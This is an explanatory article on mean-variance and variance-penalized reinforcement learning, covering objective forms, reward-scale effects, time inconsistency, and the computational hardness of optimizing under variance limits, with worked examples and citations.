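# Mean-variance and variance-penalized reinforcement learning

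## What is being optimized when return variance is penalized?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect numerical rewards. The usual aim is a high average total reward. Mean-variance reinforcement learning also aims to keep the total similar from one run to the next, either by subtracting from the average a penalty proportional to the total's variance or by setting a limit on that variance. It is a kind of risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, a family of methods that account for more than the average.

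### States, policies and returns

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, whatever path led there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can fix one action for each state, or it can give probabilities over several. Each run of a policy produces a sequence of rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, and the return is their sum, usually with a discount:

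G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If every run ends after finitely many steps, γ can equal 1, which makes the return a plain sum of the rewards.

A delivery robot at a depot has one parcel to deliver and can take a footbridge or the main road. The footbridge is a detour with a reward of −1, after which the robot always earns 10 at the door. The main road itself has a reward of 0, and the robot is equally likely to arrive early and earn 20 or arrive too late and earn 0. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return is always 9 by the footbridge and either 0 or 20 by the road. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return E[G] from that state onwards. At the depot, it is 9 for the footbridge policy and 10 for the road policy, so an agent that maximizes expected return takes the road.

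A learning agent starts without these numbers. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter by Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), divides the methods for handling this into two families. One family estimates values, often by temporal-difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate v(s) for each state, and after a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves v(s) a little towards r + γv(s′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new state. It can therefore learn during a run, before it knows the return.

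The other family searches among policies directly, often by policy gradients. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters θ. The agent runs the policy, then shifts θ to make the actions in high-return runs more probable. The shift follows the gradient of the expected return, ∇E[G] = E[G ∇log P(run)]. The agent can estimate this gradient without a model of the environment, because θ affects the probability of a run only through the policy's choices.

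### Three forms of the objective

Researchers write the trade-off between mean and variance in three main ways:

- maximize E[G] − β Var(G);
- maximize E[G] subject to Var(G) ≤ v;
- minimize Var(G) subject to E[G] ≥ m.

Var(G) = E[(G − E[G])²] is the average squared distance of the return from its mean, so returns above the mean increase it just as returns below the mean do. The risk weight β sets how much expected return the designer will give up per unit of variance, and β = 0 gives the ordinary problem of maximizing expected return.

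For the robot, the footbridge's return has mean 9 and variance 0. The road's return is either 0 or 20, each 10 away from its mean of 10, so its variance is 100. The penalized objective is therefore 9 for the footbridge and 10 − 100β for the road, and the footbridge scores higher when β exceeds 0.01.

The constrained forms require a limit on the mean or the variance instead of a weight β. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a limit often means more to a practitioner. A traffic engineer, for example, can say how much variability in delay is acceptable but may have no idea what β should be. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, reduce both constrained forms to the question of whether some policy has a mean of at least m and a variance of at most v. A fast method for answering that question could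 be used to solve either form by bisection, but the question is computationally hard.

Penalizing variance can lead to a different policy than limiting it. Suppose the limit is Var(G) ≤ 50. The footbridge is well within this limit, but the road exceeds it. The robot may also randomize, taking the road with probability p, which gives a mean of 9 + p and a variance of 101p − p². At p ≈ 0.4975 the variance is 50 and the mean is about 9.5, better than the footbridge alone. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove in general that randomized policies can beat deterministic ones under a variance limit. However, no β makes the robot randomize, because the penalized objective, 9 + p − β(101p − p²), is convex in p and its maximum is always at p = 0 or p = 1.

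The penalty is commonly justified as a way to find Pareto optima, which are policies whose mean can't be raised without raising the variance. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) introduces β for this purpose. The penalty does find Pareto optima, but it can miss many of them. In the robot's problem, every mixture of road and footbridge is a Pareto optimum, but the penalty finds none of the mixtures that give each route a positive probability.

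The Sharpe ratio, a related measure from finance, is the mean divided by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). For the road it is 10/10 = 1. For the footbridge it is 9/0, which has no finite value. To optimize the ratio, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, therefore have to assume that the variance stays above some positive number. The ratio also has no β for the designer to set. The same paper also lists a variant that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean.

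### Why β depends on the unit of reward

The variance of the return is measured in squared reward units, while the mean is measured in reward units, so the effect of the penalty coefficient β depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10, as when counting in dimes instead of dollars, multiplies the mean by 10 and the variance by 100. If β was 0.005, it must be reduced to 0.0005 to keep the same trade-off between mean and variance.

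| | Footbridge | Road | Winner at β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 9 | 10 − 0.005 × 100 = 9.5 | Road |
| Rewards × 10 | 90 | 100 − 0.005 × 10,000 = 50 | Footbridge |

The decision has flipped even though the robot, the routes and the odds are unchanged. The mean grew tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, so the break-even weight fell from 0.01 to 0.001. To keep the original preference, the designer would have to divide β by 10.

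Changing the units of reward does not change which policy a standard deviation penalty favors, because the standard deviation scales in proportion to the mean. The footbridge is preferred when the multiplier exceeds 0.1, whether rewards are in dollars or dimes. *An Alternative to Variance* (2023) also criticizes variance for its sensitivity to scale and proposes the Gini deviation, a measure of spread that grows in proportion to the return.

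Changing the discount factor can have a similar effect. If rewards have magnitude at most R, the return can be as large as R/(1 − γ), and its variance can be on the order of R²/(1 − γ)². Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the upper bound on the mean by a factor of 10 and the upper bound on the variance by a factor of 100.

A β tuned for one algorithm may not suit another, even on the same task with the same reward scale. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of estimating the variance on a 12 × 12 grid in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*. The estimates differed so much in magnitude that the team tuned β separately for each method, settling on 0.002, 0.005 and 0.01. Readers can tell very little about how cautious an agent is from β unless they also know the reward scale, the discount and the estimator.

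### Origins and appeal

Harry Markowitz proposed the mean-variance trade-off in 1952 for portfolios held over a single period, where the investor makes only one decision. In 1982 Matthew Sobel derived formulas for the variance of the discounted return in an MDP under a fixed policy, and he saw that the usual step-by-step optimization methods would not work for variance. Xia and Yu describe two later lines of work that had little contact with each other. In finance, Li and Ng solved the multi-period portfolio problem analytically in 2000, using a method that relied on the structure of that problem. In MDP research, Filar and colleagues in 1989, among others, treated variability penalties as mathematical programming problems.

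Both lines mostly assumed a known model. From about 2010, reinforcement learning researchers began using the criterion in cases where the agent has only samples. In an early paper, Tamar and colleagues (2012) developed policy-gradient algorithms for the variance limit and the Sharpe ratio and tested them on a portfolio problem.

Variance is favored partly for its simplicity. An older alternative, exponential utility, replaces the mean with −(1/k) log E[e^(−kG)], where k sets the aversion to risk. In *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013) give their impression that people seem to understand variance well and find k unintuitive. The two criteria are close when k is small, since the exponential formula is then approximately E[G] − (k/2) Var(G), an expansion that Prashanth and Fu give in terms of costs. For the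 robot's road with k = 0.02, the exact figure is about 9.01 and the approximation is 9. If k is hard to interpret, a small β should be nearly as hard to interpret, so the main advantage of variance is that an engineer can measure it and compare it with a specification.

How often the policy will run also matters. Buffet and colleagues recommend penalizing variability when a policy will be used only a few times. On a single delivery by road, the robot earns nothing half of the time. Over 10,000 independent deliveries by road, the average return has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the road's one-point advantage in mean return will almost certainly show up in the average.

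In manufacturing, uniform output is valuable in itself. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of a process that deposits material on components, where the maker wants a lot of material on each component but also wants the components to be similar. Panda and colleagues studied such a case, the production of superconducting wire. They measured quality by the critical current, the largest current the wire carries without resistive loss. They fitted a simulator to 58,240 sensor readings from 970 minutes of production and let an agent adjust the current and voltage of a heater. At β = 0.01, the standard deviation of the critical current late in a run fell 74%, from 55.4 to 14.1 amperes, while its mean fell 6.3%, from 339.7 to 318.3 amperes. That trade could be worthwhile for a maker who scraps wire outside a tolerance. However, the size of the gain depends partly on the simulator's noise, which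 follows a formula that the team chose. The formula adds extra noise near the limits of the heater's range, so the agent could reduce variation by avoiding those limits.

The same experiment casts some doubt on whether β predictably controls the trade-off between mean and variance. If a policy maximizes E[G] − β Var(G), raising β can never raise the mean or variance of the return. (A policy with a higher mean and no greater variance would also have scored higher under the smaller β.) In the wire study, however, going from β = 0.01 to β = 1 raised the mean return from 56.59 to 58.04 and its standard deviation from 2.52 to 4.16. Panda and colleagues attribute this to an excessive penalty that drives the agent into a near-constant action. That may describe the agent's behavior, but an exact optimizer would not have produced these results. Either training stopped at a local optimum, or the penalty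 applied to something other than Var(G).

### Which variance?

The second explanation is quite plausible, because several different quantities are called variance or uncertainty, and one can change without the others changing.

The mean-variance objective penalizes the spread of outcomes that remains when the model is fully known. Even if the robot knows for certain that the road gives a return of 0 or 20 with equal probability, Var(G) is still 100. Tamar and colleagues (2012) call this inherent uncertainty, and others call it aleatoric uncertainty.

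An agent can also be unsure what the model is, which is usually called parametric or epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the robot has never used the footbridge and knows only that it yields some fixed return. The robot may be very unsure what that return is, but Var(G) for the footbridge is zero because every run would give the same return. A designer may well want caution here too, but the objective E[G] − β Var(G) does not provide it. Tamar and colleagues rely on learning to reduce this uncertainty as data come in.

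Then there is the noise in a training estimate. If the robot estimates the road's value by averaging n runs, the average has a variance of 100/n: 10 after ten runs, 0.01 after ten thousand. The estimate settles down while the return stays as erratic as ever. (Variation among the single rewards within a run is a separate matter again: on the footbridge −1 and 10 differ every time, and their sum never does.)

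Panda and colleagues state their objective in terms of Var(G) but penalize a proxy for it. Their agent learns an estimate of the expected return for each state-action pair. One of their methods, random scaling, measures how much each estimate varies around its running mean during training. The other, the bootstrap, trains ten copies of the estimates, each on a random half of the experience, and measures how much the copies disagree. Both methods measure noise in the estimates. This noise can track the variance of the return, because erratic rewards keep the estimates fluctuating, but it need not match it. Their convergence proof requires only that the penalty stay bounded, and they acknowledge that the resulting policies generally need not match those obtained by penalizing the true variance.

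In the wire study, the bootstrap failed as a stand-in for return variance. At β = 0.01, the standard deviation of the return was 5.55, against 4.48 with no penalty. Panda and colleagues explain that the bootstrap responds to uncertainty about the value estimates, which was low because the simulator was accurate, while the returns varied because of noise in the process. Random scaling reduced the spread of returns by 63% at β = 0.01, which the team checked on 400 fresh runs of the trained policies. These runs are the relevant evidence, since the penalty term inside the algorithm can shrink simply because training has settled down.

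## Why does dynamic programming fail when variance counts?

Even when the penalty falls on Var(G) itself and the agent knows the model exactly, finding the best policy is harder than maximizing the average. Dynamic programming, the standard method for Markov decision processes, stops working. It solves a problem backwards: the agent finds the best action in every state at the last step, uses the resulting values to find the best action one step earlier, and continues back to the start. Without discounting, each stage applies the Bellman equation,

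v(s) = max over actions of E[r + v(s′)].

Dynamic programming relies on expectations being nested. Let S₁ be the new state and the reward so far after the agent's first step. Then the mean return is E[G] = E[E[G | S₁]], which averages the mean returns of the branches that can follow that step. Improving one branch's mean raises the overall mean by the improvement times the branch's probability, whatever the agent does in the other branches, so the agent can optimize each branch on its own.

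### The variance between branches

Variances do not nest like this. The law of total variance is

Var(G) = E[Var(G | S₁)] + Var(E[G | S₁]).

The term E[Var(G | S₁)] averages the variance within each branch, and a backward method could handle it. The term Var(E[G | S₁]) measures how far apart the branches' means are. It depends on all the branches together, even though only one occurs in any run, so the agent can't judge a change in one branch without knowing what it would do in the others.

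Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a two-step example. At the first step the agent can stop and earn 0, or gamble and earn 0 or 1 with equal probability. After gambling, it can take or refuse a further reward of 1, which is certain. That leaves four deterministic plans for an agent that gambles:

| Takes the second reward | Return after bad luck | Return after good luck | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
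| Never | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Only after bad luck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only after good luck | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Nothing is uncertain after the gamble, so all the variance in the table comes from the difference in return between the two branches. Taking the second reward after good luck always adds 0.5 to the mean. It adds 0.25 to the variance if the agent would also have taken the reward after bad luck, and 0.75 if it would have refused. At β = 1, the gain in mean outweighs the added variance in the first case but not in the second, so the best action after good luck depends on what the agent would have done after bad luck, even though that situation can no longer arise.

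Mannor and Tsitsiklis set the variance limit at zero. An agent that remembers its accumulated reward can then earn 1 for certain, by taking the second reward if the gamble fails and refusing it if the gamble pays. An agent that sees only the current state can't use the second reward to offset the first, because the gamble leads to the same state whether it pays or not. Gambling therefore always leaves this agent with some variance, so it has to stop at once and earn 0.

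The law of total variance does give a usable recursion when the policy is fixed. Write J(s) for the mean return from state s and σ²(s) for its variance. Then

σ²(s) = Var(r + γJ(s′)) + γ² E[σ²(s′)].

This has the form of an ordinary value equation, with Var(r + γJ(s′)) as the reward and γ² as the discount factor. It doesn't work for optimization because changing the policy at later states changes J, which changes the "reward" at s.

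Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, avoids this problem by prescribing the mean J(s) for every state in advance. The agent may use only actions for which r + γE[J(s′)] equals the prescribed J(s). It can choose among them independently at each state, so ordinary dynamic programming finds the policy with the least variance. But the constraint leaves very little choice. At the delivery robot's depot, a prescribed mean of 9 allows only the footbridge, and a prescribed mean of 10 allows only the road. Prescribing the means therefore requires deciding beforehand how much each branch will earn, which is most of the problem.

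### What a policy must remember, and when it should randomize

When only the mean counts, an agent can do as well as possible by choosing actions based on the current state alone. Under a variance limit, it can do better by also considering its accumulated reward or, as in the robot's choice between road and footbridge, by randomizing.

In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's one-step example, action a always gives a reward of 0, action b gives a random reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance limit is 1/2. A deterministic agent has to choose a and get 0. An agent that chooses b with probability p, and a otherwise, has a reward variance of 2p − p² (the mean square, 2p, minus the squared mean). This stays within the limit up to p = 1 − 1/√2, where the mean reward is about 0.29.

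A deterministic agent can sometimes get part of this benefit by basing its choice on a random event it remembers. In a three-step example, also from Mannor and Tsitsiklis, the process first passes through one of two states that give no reward and do not affect what follows. The agent then faces the same choice between a and b. Suppose the rarer state occurs with probability 0.1. An agent that remembers the state can choose b after the rarer one and a otherwise, for a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.19. An agent that remembers only its accumulated reward cannot do this, because that reward is 0 after either state.

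The best mean return in the two examples therefore depends on what the policy may use:

| The policy uses | Two-step example, variance limit 0 | Three-step example, variance limit 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | 0 | 0 |
| Current state and accumulated reward | 1 | 0 |
| Full history | 1 | 0.1 |
| Current state and random draws | 0 | 0.29 |
| Current state, accumulated reward and random draws | 1 | 0.29 |
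| Full history and random draws | 1 | 0.29 |

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the last two rows agree in every problem of this kind. The mean and variance of the return depend only on how often the agent reaches each augmented state (the ordinary state together with the reward accumulated so far) and on what it does there. For any policy that uses the full history, some randomized policy on the augmented state produces the same frequencies, so an agent that can randomize gains nothing from remembering the rest of its history.

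It is less clear whether a designer should want such a policy. The variance of 1/2 is calculated before the draw. In the 29% of runs where the draw selects b, the agent then takes an action with a variance of 1, twice the limit. A manufacturer who cares about the spread over many runs may accept this, but someone affected by only one run has less reason to.

No β made the robot randomize, and the same holds for the penalized objective in general. The reason lies in an identity that replaces the unknown mean with a fixed number y, an auxiliary target:

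Var(G) = min over y of E[(G − y)²].

Var(G) is the minimum of E[(G − y)²] over y, reached at y = E[G]. Maximizing E[G] − β Var(G) is therefore the same as maximizing E[G − β(G − y)²] over both the policy and y. For any fixed y, the bracketed expression is a score for the final total. A policy that chooses at random between two others has an expected score between theirs, so it can't do better than the better of the two. Xia and Yu use this identity to prove that some deterministic policy is always optimal for the penalized objective. That policy may still have to depend on the history, through the accumulated reward. In the two-step example, it does when β is greater than 2, because the history-dependent policy's certain return of 1 then exceeds the 1.5 − 0.25β from always taking the second reward.

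### Planning again after a lucky start

Suppose the agent in the two-step example gambles, wins 1, and then plans again. Its original plan was to refuse the second reward. But the return is now certain to be 1 if it refuses and 2 if it accepts. The calculation no longer includes the variance between branches, because only one branch is left. Accepting satisfies the zero-variance limit and earns more, so the agent accepts.

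It would accept after bad luck too. An agent that re-plans this way therefore ends with 1 or 2, and the variance measured from the start is 0.25, which exceeds the limit it began with. This is called time inconsistency, where a plan that is optimal at the start stops being optimal when the agent re-plans later. New information about the environment doesn't cause the change, because the agent knew from the beginning that it might win and had already decided what to do if it did.

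Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016) point out in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* that "optimal" has no single meaning without Bellman's principle, because each starting time and state can have a different best plan.

The original plan can look perverse as it unfolds. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that an agent that receives unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses later to keep the variance small. Their example produces this behavior if the gamble is made compulsory and the offer of a second reward is replaced with an option to throw away 1. If the agent never throws anything away, the objective is 0.5 − 0.25β. If it throws away 1 whenever it wins, the return is always 0, and so is the objective. When β is above 2, the first objective is negative, so the optimal plan is to throw away the winnings.

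With the auxiliary target y fixed, the score G − β(G − y)² rises with G until G reaches y + 1/(2β), then falls. The criterion can therefore give a higher score to an outcome that is worse in one branch and no better in any other, which violates monotonicity.

### Commit to the plan

One response to time inconsistency is precommitment, which means making a plan at the start and following it. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem*, compare it with two alternatives in the multi-period portfolio problem that Li and Ng solved. An investor divides wealth between a bond and risky assets over N periods and wants final wealth to have a high mean and low variance. The investor can borrow money and bet against assets without limit.

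With a single risky asset, the committed investor's stake follows a simple rule:

stake = c × (target − current wealth), where c = E[R]/E[R²].

R is the asset's return in excess of the bond's. The target depends on the initial wealth and on β, and it grows with interest. In Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's numerical example, the asset is equally likely to gain four times the interest rate or lose an amount equal to the interest rate. Ignoring interest, the rule cuts the next stake by 3/13 after each gain and raises it by 2/13 after each loss.

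So the investor bets less after winning and more after losing. If an unusually large gain carried wealth past the target, the stake would become negative, and the investor would be betting against an asset with a positive expected excess return. An investor who planned again after a gain would replace the initial wealth with the new wealth and set a higher target.

Precommitment gives the best objective value as measured at the start, but the agent must later take actions it would reject if it applied the same objective again from that point. A person or a fund may need a contract to keep to the plan. A trained policy with frozen parameters keeps to it automatically, provided that its input includes the accumulated reward. The problem returns if the system replans at each step.

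### Seek an equilibrium among later selves

A second response is to assume that the agent can't commit to its future actions. Each step then has its own decision-maker, who controls only the current action and expects later decision-makers to follow their own interests. *Existence of Markov equilibrium control in discrete time* (2023) traces this idea to Strotz's 1955 work on consistent planning and gives Björk and Murgoci's 2014 definition of an equilibrium policy. A policy is an equilibrium if, at every time and state, no other current action would do better, given that all later decision-makers follow the policy.

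Backward calculation becomes possible again, with one extra quantity to keep track of. Let V be the objective value at the next step and g the expected final return at that point, both under the later decision-makers' policy. By the law of total variance, the current decision-maker should maximize

E[V] − β Var(g).

The policy for later steps is already fixed when the calculation reaches the current step, so V and g are known functions. Each decision-maker is penalized for the variance that the current step creates and ignores variance from earlier steps.

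In the two-step example, the second decision-maker always takes the reward, and the first expects this and values the gamble at 1.5 − 0.25β. At β = 4, the equilibrium objective is 0.5, while committing to a plan gives 1. For β above 6, the first decision-maker prefers to stop and earn 0, although an agent that could commit to a plan could get 1 with certainty.

Basak and Chabakauri (2010), in *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation*, used dynamic programming to find an equilibrium policy for portfolios and called it time-consistent. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz object to the label because they define a time-consistent plan as one that is optimal for the whole problem and for every later part of it. The equilibrium policy is not optimal for the whole problem.

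The portfolio formulas show how much worse the equilibrium policy can do than commitment. The equilibrium stake does not depend on wealth, so the investor does not lower it after gains or raise it after losses. In the numerical example with N periods, the improvement in the objective over holding only the bond is proportional to 0.04N in equilibrium and to 1.04^N − 1 under commitment. These values are equal for one period, but they are 0.40 and 0.48 over ten periods and 2.0 and 6.1 over fifty. The gap would probably be smaller for an investor with a borrowing limit, since commitment relies on raising the stake after losses.

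Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also give a case in which the loss has no upper bound. Random shocks with mean zero move a quantity that starts at zero. A controller can push against them, and it tries to minimize the square of its effort plus the square of the quantity's *expected* final value. At the start, the best plan is to do nothing, which makes both terms zero. In equilibrium, each later decision-maker sees where the shocks have moved the quantity, expects a final value other than zero, and uses effort to correct it, so the loss grows with the size of the shocks.

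There may also be more than one equilibrium, as Björk and colleagues note for continuous time, and different equilibria can have different values. The approach offers a policy that no later decision-maker has a reason to abandon. This matters much more if an investor will review the strategy every quarter than if nobody will review it.

### Plan for the whole distribution

The third response keeps the committed policy but redefines the state. In their "population version" of the decision process, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz replace the investor's wealth with the probability distribution of wealth. An action is now a rule that gives an investment for every level of wealth. Applying a rule to one distribution produces the next with certainty, so the new problem is deterministic. The last distribution determines the mean and variance of final wealth, and the ordinary Bellman equation holds.

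If a large population of agents replaces the single agent in the two-step example, half of them have 0 after the gamble and half have 1. A planner who wants no variance across the whole population tells those with 0 to take the second reward and those with 1 to refuse it. A planner who starts afresh at this point gives the same instructions, so the plan is time-consistent.

The consistency comes from taking into account the branches that did not happen. A single lucky agent that considers only its own future still gains by taking the second reward. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz treat this as a question of information and prove that, from a known starting wealth, the population version gives the same policy and value as precommitment. The population version therefore offers a better justification for the committed plan and a better way to compute it, but the outcome is the same.

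Enlarging the state in this way also works for other objectives that dynamic programming can't handle directly. *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (2025) uses a similar enlargement to turn objectives that depend on the distribution of accumulated reward into dynamic programs.

The drawback of this approach is that a probability distribution can require infinitely many numbers to describe, whereas a wealth level is a single number. Xia and Yu consider the computation intractable for this reason. The portfolio problem avoids this difficulty because its optimal rule depends on the distribution only through the mean. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe another manageable case, a linear system with normally distributed noise and linear decision rules, in which the mean and variance determine the whole distribution. A general decision process may have no such shortcut.

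## How hard is it to compute the best policy under a variance limit?

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy under a variance limit is NP-hard, even for an agent that knows every reward and transition probability. There is probably no efficient algorithm that works in every case.

Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

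The input's length depends on how many digits its numbers have. A reward of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, so an algorithm that needs a million steps to handle it is slow relative to the input's length. An algorithm is pseudopolynomial if its running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers, which makes it fast when the numbers are small. A strongly NP-hard problem remains NP-hard even when all its numbers are small, so it has no pseudopolynomial algorithm unless P = NP.

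### Making rewards cancel

The proof translates SUBSET SUM, a known NP-hard problem, into the question of whether some policy has a mean of at least m and a variance of at most v. In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's version, the problem is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

For the list 3, 1, 2, the process ends at once with a return of 0 half of the time. Otherwise the agent passes through three states, choosing a reward of 3 or −3 in the first, 1 or −1 in the second, and 2 or −2 in the third. The variance limit is zero, and some runs return 0 whatever the agent does, so every run must return 0. The agent must therefore choose signs that make the three rewards cancel, such as 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, which corresponds to splitting the list into 3 and 1 + 2. For the list 3, 1, 1, every choice of signs gives an odd total, so no policy has zero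 variance.

An algorithm that can determine whether a zero-variance policy exists can therefore solve SUBSET SUM. Nothing random happens after the first step, so the agent gains nothing from remembering its accumulated reward or from randomizing, and the proof holds whether or not the agent can do either.

The problem is hard only when the numbers are large. There are about 10³⁰ ways to give each of 100 whole numbers a plus or minus sign, but if no number exceeds 100, the running total stays between −10,000 and 10,000. The agent can record which of these 20,001 totals it can reach after each number in a table of about two million entries. With thirty-digit numbers, the same table would be too large to store.

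For an agent that sees only the current state, the problem remains hard even when the numbers in it are small. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show this using another NP-hard problem, 3SAT. Its input is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds.

In the corresponding process, each clause and each variable has its own state. With m clauses, the first step leads to one of the m clause states or ends the run with a return of 0, and these m + 1 outcomes are equally likely. In a clause state, the agent picks one of the clause's three conditions. It earns 1 if the condition requires its variable to be true and −1 if false. The agent then moves to that variable's state, where it chooses a reward of 1 or −1, and the run ends.

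Zero variance again requires a return of 0 in every run, so the second reward must cancel the first. An agent that tracks its accumulated reward can easily do this by picking the opposite sign. An agent that sees only the current state must act the same way in x's state whichever clause it came from. Taking −1 there cancels the reward from clauses where it relied on x being true, but not from clauses where it relied on x being false. Its choices in the variable states therefore define a truth assignment, and it can achieve zero variance only if that assignment satisfies every clause. The rewards are all 1 or −1, so the problem is strongly NP-hard for such agents.

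### A penalty is no easier

Both proofs concern a limit on variance, and they do not directly apply to the penalized objective E[G] − β Var(G). The SUBSET SUM construction needs only a small change to cover it, though. At each state after the first step, let the agent choose between the listed number and 0, and let w be the total it collects. The return is then w half of the time and 0 otherwise, so its mean is w/2 and its variance is w²/4. The objective is

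w/2 − βw²/4 = 1/(4β) − (β/4)(w − 1/β)²,

which peaks at w = 1/β. For the list 3, 1, 2, an equal split needs a group that adds up to 3, so β should be 1/3. The agent can collect exactly 3 and reach the peak of 0.75. For the list 3, 1, 1, the target is 2.5 and β is 0.4. The agent can collect 2 or 3 but not 2.5, and its best objective is 0.6, short of the peak of 0.625. An algorithm that computes the best penalized objective would therefore solve SUBSET SUM too. Fixing β in advance doesn't help, because rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing β.

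The 3SAT construction also carries over. If β is greater than (m + 1)/2, any policy whose return is not always 0 has a negative objective. An agent that sees only the current state can then reach an objective of 0 only if some assignment satisfies every clause.

Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022) prove a stronger result in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, for processes that have no negative rewards and run until they reach a goal rather than for a fixed number of steps. Deciding whether the best penalized objective reaches a given value is EXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either, even if P = NP. If no state can occur twice in a run, the problem is still PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as anything in NP and probably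 harder.

Piribauer and colleagues also show that an optimal policy has to keep track of accumulated reward only up to a certain bound, which an algorithm can compute in polynomial time. Once the total passes the bound, the optimal agent collects as little further reward as it can, because extra reward would raise the penalty by more than it raises the mean.

Other risk criteria are also this hard to optimize. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) studies whether some policy keeps the total cost within a budget with at least a given probability. This problem is also PSPACE-hard when no state repeats and EXPTIME-hard in general, and Piribauer and colleagues build their hardness proof for variance on it. Variance is easier to evaluate, though. For a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, it can be computed by solving a set of linear equations. Haase and Kiefer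 show that computing the probability of staying on budget is at least as hard as any problem in NP, even when there are no decisions to make.

The problem becomes easy if the designer insists on the highest possible mean and uses variance only to break ties. Piribauer and colleagues solve this version in polynomial time by computing the highest mean return from each state, removing every action that falls short of it, and minimizing variance over the remaining actions. All the remaining policies have the same mean return from every state, so later choices no longer affect the variance between branches. Xia's method of prescribing the mean at every state works for the same reason, and it can use policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it. But breaking ties doesn't help the delivery robot, which would have to take the main road because no other policy has a mean of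 10.

### Second moments and linear programs

Mannor and Tsitsiklis get further by working with the second moment, E[G²], instead of the variance. They express the choice of policy as a linear program, which means optimizing a linear function under linear constraints. Its unknowns are the probabilities that the agent is in a given augmented state and takes a given action at each step. The constraints make the probability of being in an augmented state equal to the probability of arriving there. If P(w) is the probability that the final total is w, then

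E[G] = Σ w P(w) and E[G²] = Σ w² P(w).

Both are linear in the unknowns. The variance, E[G²] − E[G]², is not, because it subtracts the square of the mean. The difference shows up when the robot randomizes:

| Policy | Mean | Second moment | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 9 | 81 | 0 |
| Main road | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| Each with probability 1/2 | 9.5 | 140.5 | 50.25 |

The mixture's second moment is exactly halfway between the other two, but its variance is 0.25 above the halfway point. In general, choosing between two policies with probabilities p and 1 − p gives a variance equal to the weighted average of their variances plus p(1 − p) times the squared difference of their means. The robot therefore can't have a mean of 9.5 and a variance of 50. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the set of achievable (mean, variance) pairs is not convex here.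 The achievable (mean, second moment) pairs always form a convex polygon, which linear programming can handle.

If the mean must equal m exactly, a variance limit of v becomes E[G²] ≤ v + m², which is linear, so a linear program can decide whether a suitable policy exists. If the mean only has to be at least m, the right-hand side contains the square of an unknown mean and the constraint is no longer linear. Mannor and Tsitsiklis did not find an exact pseudopolynomial algorithm for this case and left open whether there is one. They also found none for minimizing the variance, even with no condition on the mean. Maximizing the variance is easier, because maximizing E[G²] − E[G]² over a convex polygon is a standard convex optimization problem.

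The size of the linear program depends on how many different reward totals the agent can accumulate. If the rewards are whole numbers between −K and K and a run has T steps, there are at most 2KT + 1 totals for each ordinary state. With 20 states, 20 steps and rewards of up to 10, there are at most 8,020 augmented states. Recording the same rewards to the nearest thousandth raises this maximum to about 8 million.

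Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give an approximation method for the original problem, where the mean must be at least m. It divides the possible means into narrow intervals and uses a linear program to find the smallest second moment in each. Subtracting the square of the interval's upper end gives an estimate of the smallest variance in that interval. The method then takes the lowest estimate among the intervals that reach m or lie above it. If v*(m) is the true minimum variance and v̂(m) is the estimate, the method guarantees that

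v*(m − ν) − ε ≤ v̂(m) ≤ v*(m + ν) + ε.

The designer can make the tolerances ν and ε as small as desired, and the running time is polynomial in 1/ν, 1/ε and K. The method is pseudopolynomial because its running time depends on K in this way. If the rewards are not whole numbers, the method first rounds them down to multiples of a small unit.

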